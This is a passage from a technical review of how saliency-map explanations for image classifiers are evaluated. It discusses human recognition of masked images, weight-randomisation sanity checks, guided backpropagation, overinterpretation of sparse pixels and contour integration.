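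The test assumes that people and networks use the same parts of a picture, but even if they do, they may need to see different amounts of those parts to reach a decision. If a network needs twice as much of a boat as a person does, a mask that reveals just enough for people may reveal too little for the network, even if the saliency map is right. Comparing curves of recognition against revealed area for people and the network can show this difference, which a test at a single area would miss.

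### Recognition in a fifth of a second or less

The most recent of these experiments tests drawings as well as masks. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, developed a program that explains a classifier's answer with a sketch. To test it, they showed faces, each with one of six expressions, to 176 people, after excluding 290 others who failed a screening test. Each face appeared in one of six forms: the full photograph, a Grad-CAM heat map alone, a photograph masked by that map, a simple outline, a sketch from an earlier program, or a sketch from the new one.

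In the main trials, the picture appeared for 33 to 167 milliseconds, with a pattern of random lines before and after it, which limits further processing. Participants then chose one of six expressions, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the expression that the network had predicted.

Zhang and colleagues point out that participants had to recognise the expression that the visualisation conveyed, not predict what the network would output. Predicting the output, which researchers call forward simulation, tests whether an explanation helps people anticipate the model. A person can recognise an expression without knowing that a model exists. The same is true of the task in every recognition experiment described so far, but most of the researchers don't say so.

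At 33 milliseconds, people matched the network's prediction more often with the outline (p < 0.0011) and the new sketch (p = 0.007) than with the full photograph. At longer display times, the full photograph did best. The masked photograph was easier to interpret than the heat map alone, which gave the lowest scores and was the only kind of picture for which scores didn't improve with longer viewing.

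Showing people a heat map alone comes close to testing whether they can guess the answer from a mask's shape. The heat map's failure suggests that the shape revealed little for Grad-CAM maps of faces. This may not hold for boats or dogs, because Grad-CAM's blobs on a face don't trace the outline of anything, while a finer map of a boat might trace the boat's outline.

The sketch results should be interpreted more cautiously. The program draws each sketch by adjusting its lines until a separate vision-and-language model rates it as similar to both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression. If the network predicts "angry", the program favours lines that look angry. People's recognition of the sketches then shows that the drawings convey the prediction well, but it reveals little about why the network made that prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe this part of the process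 as going beyond the original classifier.

### How the designs differ

| Study | Visible share of the picture | Task | Wrong answers offered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langlois and colleagues | 50% | Choose a caption after about 200 ms | Captions of other photographs | Mask from another photograph |
| Müller and colleagues | 5% | Say whether a label fits, without a time limit | A random category, then a similar one | Segments that people chose |
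| Lu and colleagues | 5% upwards | Choose a label, with repeated attempts | Several random labels | Random map |
| Biessmann and Refiano | 5% to 60% | Choose an emotion or "I don't know" | The other emotion | Other attribution methods |
| Fel and colleagues | 1% to 100% of the important pixels | Animal or not, within 550 ms | The other answer | Networks viewing the same pictures |
| *SketchXplain* | Whatever the map highlighted | Choose an expression after 33 to 167 ms | Five other expressions | Full photograph and drawings |

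These studies differ in the number of possible answers and in the revealed area, so their accuracies can't be compared directly, only their rankings of the methods.

Only two of the studies compared saliency maps with a control that should be uninformative. A mask from another photograph keeps the texture of a real saliency map, whereas a random map scatters single pixels over the whole picture. With 10% of the pixels revealed, a random map gives a noisy version of the picture at roughly 70 by 70 pixels, from which people can often recognise the general scene. Grad-CAM at 10% shows only one or two solid patches. If Grad-CAM beats the random map, both the position and the texture of the visible part may have contributed. Comparing Grad-CAM with randomly placed patches of the same size would separate the two effects.

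### Is the ranking of methods stable?

The clearest conflict is that guided backpropagation did best in the 2021 experiment, while Grad-CAM did best in the one by Lu and colleagues. Both experiments used large numbers of online workers, so chance variation between people is unlikely to explain the difference.

The kind of picture may explain some of the difference in results, as it did in the experiments with scenes. Most of the 25 photographs in the 2021 study had an obvious main subject, and Müller and colleagues also found Grad-CAM weak on objects. But Grad-CAM won on animals and plates of food, which are objects too. The studies also used different networks, AlexNet in one and ResNet50 in the other.

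The different results seem more likely to come from how the researchers turned maps into masks. Langlois and colleagues blurred each map before thresholding it and revealed half of the picture. Lu and colleagues revealed pixels in order of their scores, starting with the top 5%, which is about 2,500 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. With Grad-CAM, those pixels might form a single patch 50 pixels across, in which an animal's face is visible. With guided backpropagation, they are scattered along many thin edges, so a viewer sees lines and dots. Blurring merges the dots into larger visible areas, which removes most of this disadvantage. Langlois and colleagues also combined guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad averaging, whereas Lu and colleagues tested the two separately.

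Connected openings can't fully explain how well people recognise masked images, because XRAI also marks connected areas and did badly on rooms. The content of a patch also matters. For example, a table leg is a connected region but is almost no use for recognising a dining room.

One experiment could settle much of this. It would use one network and one set of photographs, with equal numbers of objects, rooms and landscapes, and make masks from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, with and without blurring, that reveal 5% or 50% of each image. If guided backpropagation did better only after blurring, its lead in 2021 would be due to the blur as much as to the method. If Grad-CAM did better at 5% and worse at 50%, the revealed area would explain the conflict. Either result would mean that a ranking holds only for a particular way of making masks, so anyone who changed the threshold or the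 blur would have to test the methods again.

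## Can people recognise the image when the map says little about the model?

In the 2021 experiment, guided backpropagation produced the masks that helped people most. In other networks, this method produces almost the same map whichever label it is meant to explain. If it mainly redraws the edges in a photograph, people will recognise a boat better through its own mask than through one from another photograph, whatever the network has learned about boats. This is the strongest objection to treating good recognition as a sign that a map is faithful to the model.

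### How guided backpropagation redraws a picture

Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient in that it also sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives the effect of this step in a small convolutional network with random weights.

A patch of two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let the left pixel be 0 and the right pixel 1, and let four filters look at the patch, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The first two give a sum of 1 and respond. The other two give −1 and stay silent. Now suppose there are two copies of each filter, one that raises the boat score (a connection of +1) and one that lowers it (−1). The ordinary gradient adds up the responding filters, each multiplied by its connection:

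(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (0, 0).

Guided backpropagation drops the two negative terms:

(1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2).

The result is the patch at twice its strength. If the dog score uses the same filters with every connection reversed, guided backpropagation again returns (0, 2).

When a network has many random filters, those that respond to an image patch all point roughly towards it, so their average reproduces it. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative connections cancel and leave noise. Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the guided map of a random three-layer network is approximately the input picture, regardless of the class. The number of filters needed grows with filter size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A network without small local filters would need far more units, and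 in Nie and colleagues' tests one with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

### What changes in a trained network

Training makes the filters selective. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out of the guided map, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. To find out which layers matter, they kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and randomised everything above it. The more trained convolutional layers they kept, the more of the background disappeared. With those layers kept, randomising the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference.

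Those final layers combine the evidence into a score for each class. A map that does not depend on them can show which parts of the picture get through the network's filters, but not which parts led the network to classify it as "boat" rather than "dog". Nie and colleagues also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the guided maps differed far less than the plain gradient maps did. When they altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

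*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports the same weakness in several related methods, including common versions of layerwise relevance propagation. Many of these methods pass relevance down through a chain of matrices with no negative numbers. Multiplying by such matrices pulls different vectors towards the same direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. After one multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), their similarity is 0.8, and after three it is 0.997. By the time the relevance reaches the pixels, the choice of class affects little except the map's overall strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

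This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra condition makes the backward pass non-linear. For that method, Sixt and colleagues rely on the earlier analysis and on their own tests, in which the guided map of VGG-16 stayed the same after they randomised the last layer.

This account may also explain why guided backpropagation alone didn't help workers pick out the intended object in Selvaraju and colleagues' two-object photographs. The visualisation probably showed both objects about equally well. Most of the 25 photographs in the 2021 study had one obvious subject, so participants could do well without any information about the class.

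SmoothGrad doesn't solve the problem in the 2021 maps, because averaging 30 maps that barely depend on the class gives another map that barely depends on it. Neither group tested AlexNet, which is a better reason for caution. AlexNet has the same components, but its first filters are 11 by 11 pixels, and the analysis implies that larger filters reconstruct an image less precisely unless there are more of them.

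### Randomising the weights

A more general way to test whether a map depends on the model is to destroy what the model has learned and recompute the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this in two ways.

The parameter test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights remain. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The data test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned what a boat looks like, so if a saliency method explains how networks recognise boats, its map for this network should differ from its map for one trained on the correct labels.

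The comparison used four measures of similarity between maps. Two are rank correlations, one that keeps the sign of each value and one that ignores it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges in the two maps. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
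|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, but its SSIM stayed high |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | The map looked similar, but its positive and negative values no longer matched |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation test and that guided backpropagation fails it. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure, because its SSIM after randomisation was about as high as that of guided backpropagation. Even so, the results are awkward for grading maps by human recognition, because guided backpropagation failed most clearly but gave the highest d′ in 2021, above Grad-CAM's.

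In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided map from the trained network looked almost the same as the map from a network with random weights. Both maps followed the outlines of the bones, so both would have looked convincing to a doctor.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The guided maps looked most like the edge detector's output. The researchers warn that a viewer who sees the edges of the right object may mistake them for an explanation of the network's answer.

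Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation maps didn't change even when every layer was random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug corrected, guided backpropagation largely ignores the later layers but does depend on the early ones, which agrees with the theory.

### Does failing the test mean that a map is useless?

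*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of photographs can make an attribution method fail a sanity check. If a picture contains one centred object and little else, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Their maps will then be similar even if the attribution method describes each network correctly.

They treat the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both the network and the pictures used to test it. Let S(x; Mₜ) be the map of picture x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) the map from a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

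Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x),

where the last factor is the probability of each task given the picture. Testing only ordinary object recognition leaves out other tasks for which the correct map would look different.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, a network had to report either a handwritten digit or a shape added beside it. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the object from the other. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the trained network's guided maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's guided maps highlighted both pictures.

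This shows that guided maps can reflect training. It doesn't show that they can separate two labels within one network, because each comparison was between networks. A network trained to ignore baboons may well learn convolutional filters that stop responding to them, and maps from guided backpropagation would reflect that. The evidence is also mainly example maps. But the criticism applies to the masks people saw. On a photograph of a lone boat, a mask from a random network might reveal the boat simply because the photograph shows nothing else.

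Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so this factor is tiny and the maps count as very different. An attribution method that returned fresh noise every time would pass with an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

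Their second objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a smooth stretch of water, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should leave the water blank both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should have some similarity. Randomising a layer may also barely change the output if the network has skip connections, which carry signals around the layer. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's class scores before and after such a change were still strongly related.

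They also compared methods by replacing patches of a picture with a blurred copy and recording how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes much better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although all three had done better than it in the randomisation test. This is the best evidence that guided maps contain some information about what affects the output, but it doesn't establish that the information is specific to a class. When a photograph has one main object, blurring that object will usually lower the score, so any map that marks the object will predict the change.

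Later work mostly keeps the test but gives it less weight. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists parameter randomisation as a measure of fidelity. It also describes a version by Hedström and others (2024) that averages the results over noisy copies of the input, which should reduce the advantage of noisy maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the test to the last three layers of a VGG-16 network as a "complementary diagnostic tool", because of the problems that Binder and colleagues described. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

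*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, and that their values aren't scores for how much each location matters. This interpretation may support using the maps as pictures, but it makes them harder to justify as masks, because thresholding a map to make a mask assumes that its values are such scores.

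### The two saliency models without a trained network

In the 2021 study, Graph-Based Visual Saliency (GBVS) and Boolean Map based Saliency (BMS) predicted the human maps about as well as the best network maps did, although neither method has learned to classify images. A map can therefore predict the human maps well without showing how a classifier works.

BMS looks for enclosed regions. GBVS first computes maps of contrast, brightness and edge direction, according to the *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"*. It then links the locations in each map into a graph to find places that look unusual for their surroundings, and concentrates the scores on the most unusual ones.

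Langlois and colleagues present this result as favourable to networks, because AlexNet's maps did as well as those of GBVS and BMS, even though only GBVS and BMS were designed to predict human attention. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict where people look. The same result is a problem for testing faithfulness, because if contrast and enclosure alone produce a map that resembles human data just as closely, the resemblance is poor evidence about what AlexNet learned.

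The comparison uses correlations between maps, which Langlois and colleagues show in charts without giving the values for GBVS and BMS in the text. Two maps can correlate equally well with human data and still mark different places, so we can't tell from the comparison whether masks made from GBVS or BMS maps would have helped people as much as the ones from AlexNet.

### The missing control

None of the recognition experiments described so far included masks from a randomised network, so the natural next experiment would repeat the recognition task with masks that contain no information about the trained network. The nearest comparison is a numerical one in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces an attribution method called SEAMS. It compares SEAMS masks from a trained network with those from a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation was 0.278,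 and the overlap (the area that both masks mark divided by the area that either marks) was only 0.042.

That low overlap shows that the masks changed, but not necessarily that the two networks favour opposite regions. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share p of the picture have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.042 when p is 8%. The low overlap also does not show whether people would find one set of masks more useful than the other.

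A version with human viewers could work as follows.

1. Take the trained AlexNet and make several copies with different random weights in every layer. Several are necessary because a single random network might happen to suit the photographs.
2. Make more copies in which only the fully connected layers are random.
3. Compute guided backpropagation maps from all these networks, for the same photographs and the same labels.
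4. Add maps from an edge detector and from GBVS, which need no network.
5. Blur and threshold every map so that each mask reveals the same area, with openings of similar size, and show each pixel either at full brightness or not at all.
6. For each source, make incorrect masks from its maps of other photographs, and measure d′ with both kinds of mask.

If researchers again tuned the blur to human data, but only for the trained network, that network's masks would have an unfair advantage. Researchers could instead use one blur for every source, or tune the blur separately for each source on photographs that don't appear in the recognition task. An edge detector's map is mostly zeros, so without blurring first, applying a 50% threshold would mean choosing arbitrarily among locations with a value of zero.

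Revealing 50% of the image would probably be too much. If the masks from the trained and random networks have a correlation of 0.6 after thresholding, they share 80% of the region they reveal. People might then recognise the image equally well with either mask, even though the maps differ in places that matter. Testing 5%, 10% and 20% as well would make such differences easier to detect.

The outcome is hard to predict. Maps from random networks reproduce the whole picture, whereas trained filters remove much of the background, so a map from a fully randomised AlexNet might uncover sky and shore as readily as the boat and help people less. Randomising only the final layers is a better test, because the work on VGG-16 suggests that the guided maps would be almost the same as the trained network's.

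### Which results would count for or against the map?

The table gives made-up values, in d′, for the benefit of the correct mask for each source of masks. The part of the benefit that depends on training is the trained network's value minus the randomised network's.

| Trained network | Fully randomised | Edge detector | GBVS | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Training makes the masks much more useful, which gives some support to faithfulness |
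| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | The map depends on training, but people gain no more from it than from contrast and edges |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | The picture explains nearly all of the benefit, so recognition says almost nothing about the trained network |

The last row would most weaken a claim that the map is faithful because people can recognise the masked image. It would show that people's success is no reason to believe the trained network relies on the boat's edges. The map could still be right, since the network might rely on those edges too.

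Even the first row would support only a limited claim. Training may give the convolutional layers filters that respond to boats, and a guided map would then reveal boats whether or not the final layers used those filters. For the benefit to support the stronger claim that the masks reflect how the network chose its label, it would have to fall when the final layers are random. If it stayed at 1.0, the masks would reflect only what the filters detect.

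Photographs with two subjects would test this more directly. Researchers could take a picture of a boat and a dog and make one mask for each label from the same trained network. If the maps are specific to the class, people should see mainly the boat through the boat mask and mainly the dog through the dog mask. If people name both equally often whichever mask they see, the maps don't separate the evidence for the two labels. Selvaraju and colleagues' results suggest that guided backpropagation would do badly on this test.

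Using the recognition task and the randomisation test together would also rule out at least two failures that one test alone could miss. Noise passes the randomisation test, but people get no benefit from the correct mask. An edge detector may give people a large benefit, but it fails the randomisation test because its output stays the same when the network changes.

A statistically insignificant difference between two benefits wouldn't show that they are equal, so researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible. If the difference in benefit varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5 in d′, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.2 either side of the average with 25 photographs, and about 0.1 with 100. A study the size of the 2021 experiment could therefore distinguish the first row of the table from the third, but might miss a small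 contribution from training.

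## Can a map be right about the model when people cannot recognise what it shows?

A map can be right about the model even when people can't recognise what it shows. In the example of the classifier that relied on ripples, the faithful map marked the water, and people couldn't find a boat in it. In more extreme cases, real networks confidently classify a picture from a few scattered pixels that mean almost nothing to people. If a saliency map marked those pixels, people would fail the recognition task even though the map correctly showed what the network used.

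### How few pixels a network needs

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for such pixels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They say that a network "overinterprets" a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their tool is the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S for which

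f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, f_c is the probability the network gives to its original answer, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search starts with the whole picture and progressively masks pixels.

1. Try hiding each visible pixel in turn, and hide the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least.
2. Repeat until every pixel is hidden.
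3. Uncover the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches τ.

A CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion, so for ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to hide at a time. This shortcut may return a larger subset than necessary, but they ran each subset through the network to confirm that it was sufficient.

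The table gives results for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The subset sizes are for a threshold of 0.99. The last two columns show the networks' accuracy on pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels.

| Network | Average size of a sufficient subset | Accuracy on whole pictures | Accuracy on the last 5% to be hidden | Accuracy on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
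| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The subsets contained 22 to 26 pixels on average. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to stay at 90% confidence, but this varied by class, from 1.1% for a bearskin hat to 40.0% for an English foxhound.

Carter and colleagues also asked four volunteers to sort 100 partly masked CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten categories. The volunteers were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score roughly 94% on the whole pictures. The researchers suspect that colour explains the above-chance score at 5%, since blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

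The size of the gap between people and networks is hard to interpret. The researchers used only pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence, which favours the networks. More importantly, they didn't show people a random 5% of the pixels for comparison. At this resolution, 5% is 51 isolated dots, and perhaps nobody could recognise a boat from so few, wherever they lay. People's low score may therefore be due as much to the pixels being scattered as to which pixels were chosen.

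Other networks also classified these subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same subsets, and VGG16 reached 27.5%. If a near-copy of the network usually can't classify images from this evidence, people's failure to recognise them is a poor test of whether the evidence is real.

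### Sufficient pixels may not be the ones the network relied on

These subsets are right about the network in one sense, because it gives the same answer from those pixels alone. That doesn't prove that it relied on them when classifying the whole photograph. There are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 26 pixels out of 1,024, and a search through so many possibilities may find a combination that happens to trigger the answer. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberate search to find masks that made a network call a bird a frog. A heavily masked picture is also unlike anything in the network's training data, which complicates every test of this kind.

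Carter and colleagues answer part of this objection by training new networks on only the 5% subsets. These networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, so they conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns. But the original network's answer had guided the choice of pixels in both the training and test pictures. That choice may therefore carry information about the answer, the same leak that Rong and colleagues found in the shapes of masks.

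The random subsets don't have this leak, and networks trained and tested on them still reached 50% to 54% accuracy. This is far below 92% but about five times the accuracy of guessing, so scattered pixels do contain information about the class that a network can learn to use.

The position of the subsets is less certain. On ImageNet, they clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, the gradient shortcut also produced subsets near the edges, whereas the slower search had not done so in the same way. Both kinds of subset were sufficient, so one network can have several correct maps of sufficient pixels for the same picture, and the search method partly determines which one a viewer sees.

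### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

How can dots that look like noise identify a boat? A network can add up many cues that are each almost worthless. Suppose that 50 pixels each differ slightly between photographs of boats and dogs, so that one pixel alone gives a d′ of 0.4. With the best threshold and equally common classes, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), or 58% for a single pixel. If the pixels vary independently, their combined d′ is

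0.4 × √50 ≈ 2.8,

which gives an accuracy of 92%. A network can learn from thousands of labelled pictures how much weight to give each pixel. A person sees 50 coloured dots and has never had a reason to learn those weights.

Carter and colleagues also found overinterpretation in a network trained to resist adversarial changes, which are too small for people to notice. They cite work by Ilyas and others (2019) as suggesting that such networks rely on more meaningful features. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped somewhat. The sufficient subsets grew larger because each had to be enough for all the networks at once.

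A different kind of failure occurs when the evidence is in the background. People can recognise what the mask shows, but it isn't the object they have to name. In one ImageNet picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. People might guess "panda" from bamboo if the other captions were "pizza" and "traffic light", but the sky would help them very little in identifying the traffic light.

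Carter and colleagues warn that an attribution method biased towards regions people find sensible would make such a network look more trustworthy than it is. Choosing attribution methods by how well people recognise the masked pictures would select for that bias.

### When a mask breaks the contours

A mask can break up an object in a way that impairs recognition more for people than for a network, even when both rely on that object. People recognise partly hidden objects by joining separate pieces of an edge into a continuous outline, a process called contour integration. A mask made of scattered pixels leaves them few pieces of edge to join.

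In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) measured how recognition of an object depends on the number of marks tracing its contours. They took photographs of 48 everyday objects, such as pans and boots, without backgrounds and replaced each object with small marks along its contours. The number of marks ranged from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and chose from 12 categories. The researchers gave the same task to many networks, first unchanged and then with an added simple classifier trained on 120 fragmented pictures for each number of marks.

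The fitted accuracy curve for people is 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51, where x is the percentage of marks. For pretrained networks, it is 0.04 ln(x) − 0.03 without the added classifier and 0.09 ln(x) + 0.03 with it. The table gives the accuracies calculated from these curves.

| Marks present | People | Networks as they were | Networks with an added classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% | 9% | 30% |
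| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 60% | 68% | 13% | 40% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Doubling the number of marks raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, but by only 3 for the unmodified networks and 6 for those with an added classifier. Most of the networks did well with unbroken contours and full-colour photographs, so their problem was with the fragments rather than the objects. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe models as "barely above chance" at 35% even with the added classifier, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% accuracy on their own curve, since guessing would give 8.3%.

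The half of the participants who saw short lines that followed the direction of the contour did much better than the half who saw round dots (a difference of 1.96 standard deviations). Isolated pixels in a sparse mask are more like the dots, because a single pixel has no direction. Two masks that reveal the same area can therefore differ greatly in how much they help people, depending on whether the visible pieces are long enough to show which way an edge runs.

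The percentages can't be converted into revealed area, because all the marks lay on the contours of a clean object, while a saliency mask also uncovers parts of the background and the object's interior. The comparison still suggests a check for masks like those of Carter and colleagues. Researchers could enlarge each selected pixel into a small patch, then compare how well people recognise images from these patches and from equally large patches in random places. If people did well only with the selected patches, the network's pixels lay near evidence that people can use, and the scattering had hidden it from them. The patches would also reveal material that the network didn't need, so success would show only that the useful evidence was nearby.

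Contours may have had the opposite effect in the 2021 experiment. People who saw a boat through one of AlexNet's masks could join the visible edges into a hull. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 15 versions of AlexNet without an added classifier. The best version averaged 16% accuracy across all conditions, including the intact photographs, while people averaged 59%. AlexNet may have marked the right edges without being able to use them as an outline.

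### Three meanings of "human-relevant"

Researchers often say that a network does or doesn't use "human-relevant features". The phrase can refer to where people look, to a region that is enough for people to recognise the image, or to a feature that people and the network both use. A network can use human-relevant features in one of these senses but not in another.

Where people look varies between viewers and tasks. Christian and colleagues compared the gaze of pairs of people looking at the same picture. The average correlation was 0.27 in a task about what somebody in the picture was attending to, and 0.25 in a general description task. The average gaze maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.66, so the instructions changed where people looked.

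People can also recognise a scene from regions they would normally ignore. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces a method for explaining models that answer questions about pictures, describes a case in which the model answered correctly from the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. The map matched human attention poorly, but the paper argues that this doesn't make the model's evidence invalid. Most people could probably name the sport from the lines too, so the region would be human-relevant in the sense of being sufficient, even though it doesn't attract their gaze.

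The test with masked images measures whether the visible regions are enough for people to recognise the object. It can't establish that people and the network use the same feature, because a mask controls which locations are visible but doesn't change what is inside them. Suppose a person and a network can each recognise a wooden boat from its hull alone, and neither can recognise it without the hull. The person uses the outline of the bow, while the network uses the texture of the planks. A faithful map marks the hull, and both recognise the boat in the masked image. The experimenter can detect the difference only by changing what is inside the region.

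| What is visible | Person's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hull | Boat | Boat |
| The hull's outline, filled with plain grey | Boat | Something else |
| The planks, cut into squares and rearranged | Something else | Boat |

The example is made up, but the contrast between texture and shape is well known. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite two 2018 studies, one by Geirhos and others and one by Baker and others, which found that networks classified objects largely by texture. Fel and colleagues describe the same distinction as one between "where" and "how": two observers may agree on which regions matter but use them differently to reach a decision. Their rapid categorisation task addresses the "how" by measuring how fast accuracy rises as more of the region appears, but two observers could have identical accuracy curves while one relied on outlines and the other on texture.

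In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) treats this as a limit of saliency maps in general, because they show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there. He reports that such maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but did little to help them understand models in complex ones. He turned to methods that extract recurring visual patterns, or "concepts", from a network and estimate how much each one matters. For the boat, such a method might identify "planks" as the important concept, which a heat map over the hull can't do.

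### Are newer networks becoming more like people?

The answer depends on the measure. The decline that Linsley and colleagues reported concerns brain recordings and maps of important regions. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they became better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks explained less. The pattern was similar in a second set of recordings, where EVA-02, a network from 2023 that exceeds human accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

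They also compared networks' gradient maps with human maps from ClickMe, one of the online games that supplied Fel and colleagues' human maps. A ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes came closest, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. Linsley and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks match people less well because they use background textures, overall image statistics and printed labels.

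The pixels Carter and colleagues found make that explanation plausible, but the maps alone can't confirm it. One reason is that the human maps record only what players believe matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) overstates what the ClickMe maps show when it calls them a direct measure of the evidence people rely on. The players' beliefs have some basis, though, because Linsley and colleagues report that the marked regions help people classify objects more than regions that merely stand out.

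Brain recordings have a different weakness. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with activity in the human visual cortex and found that several matched it about equally well despite large differences in design, training data and purpose. A high match score therefore doesn't identify which features a model uses, and a small difference between two scores may mean little.

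Networks trained on more data tend to integrate contours more like people do. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 1,038 networks and found that accuracy on fragmented objects correlated with training set size at 0.81. Networks with more training data also benefited more from lines than from dots, as people do. GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without an added classifier. Network design mattered much less than the amount of data.

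These findings can all be true, because a network can be able to use a feature without relying on it. A network trained on billions of pictures may recognise a boat from broken contours when nothing else is available, yet use the water or the planks when given an ordinary photograph. The studies also order the networks differently, one by accuracy on ImageNet and the other by the size of the training set.

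People and models can also be compared by their mistakes, without a saliency map. If two observers use the same features, a distortion that destroys those features should make them fail on the same pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested several kinds of distortion and found that people's errors agreed with one another more than with those of almost any model. The paper concludes that people share more features with each other than with the models. Agreement in errors is more direct evidence about features than a match between maps, although it doesn't show which features differ.

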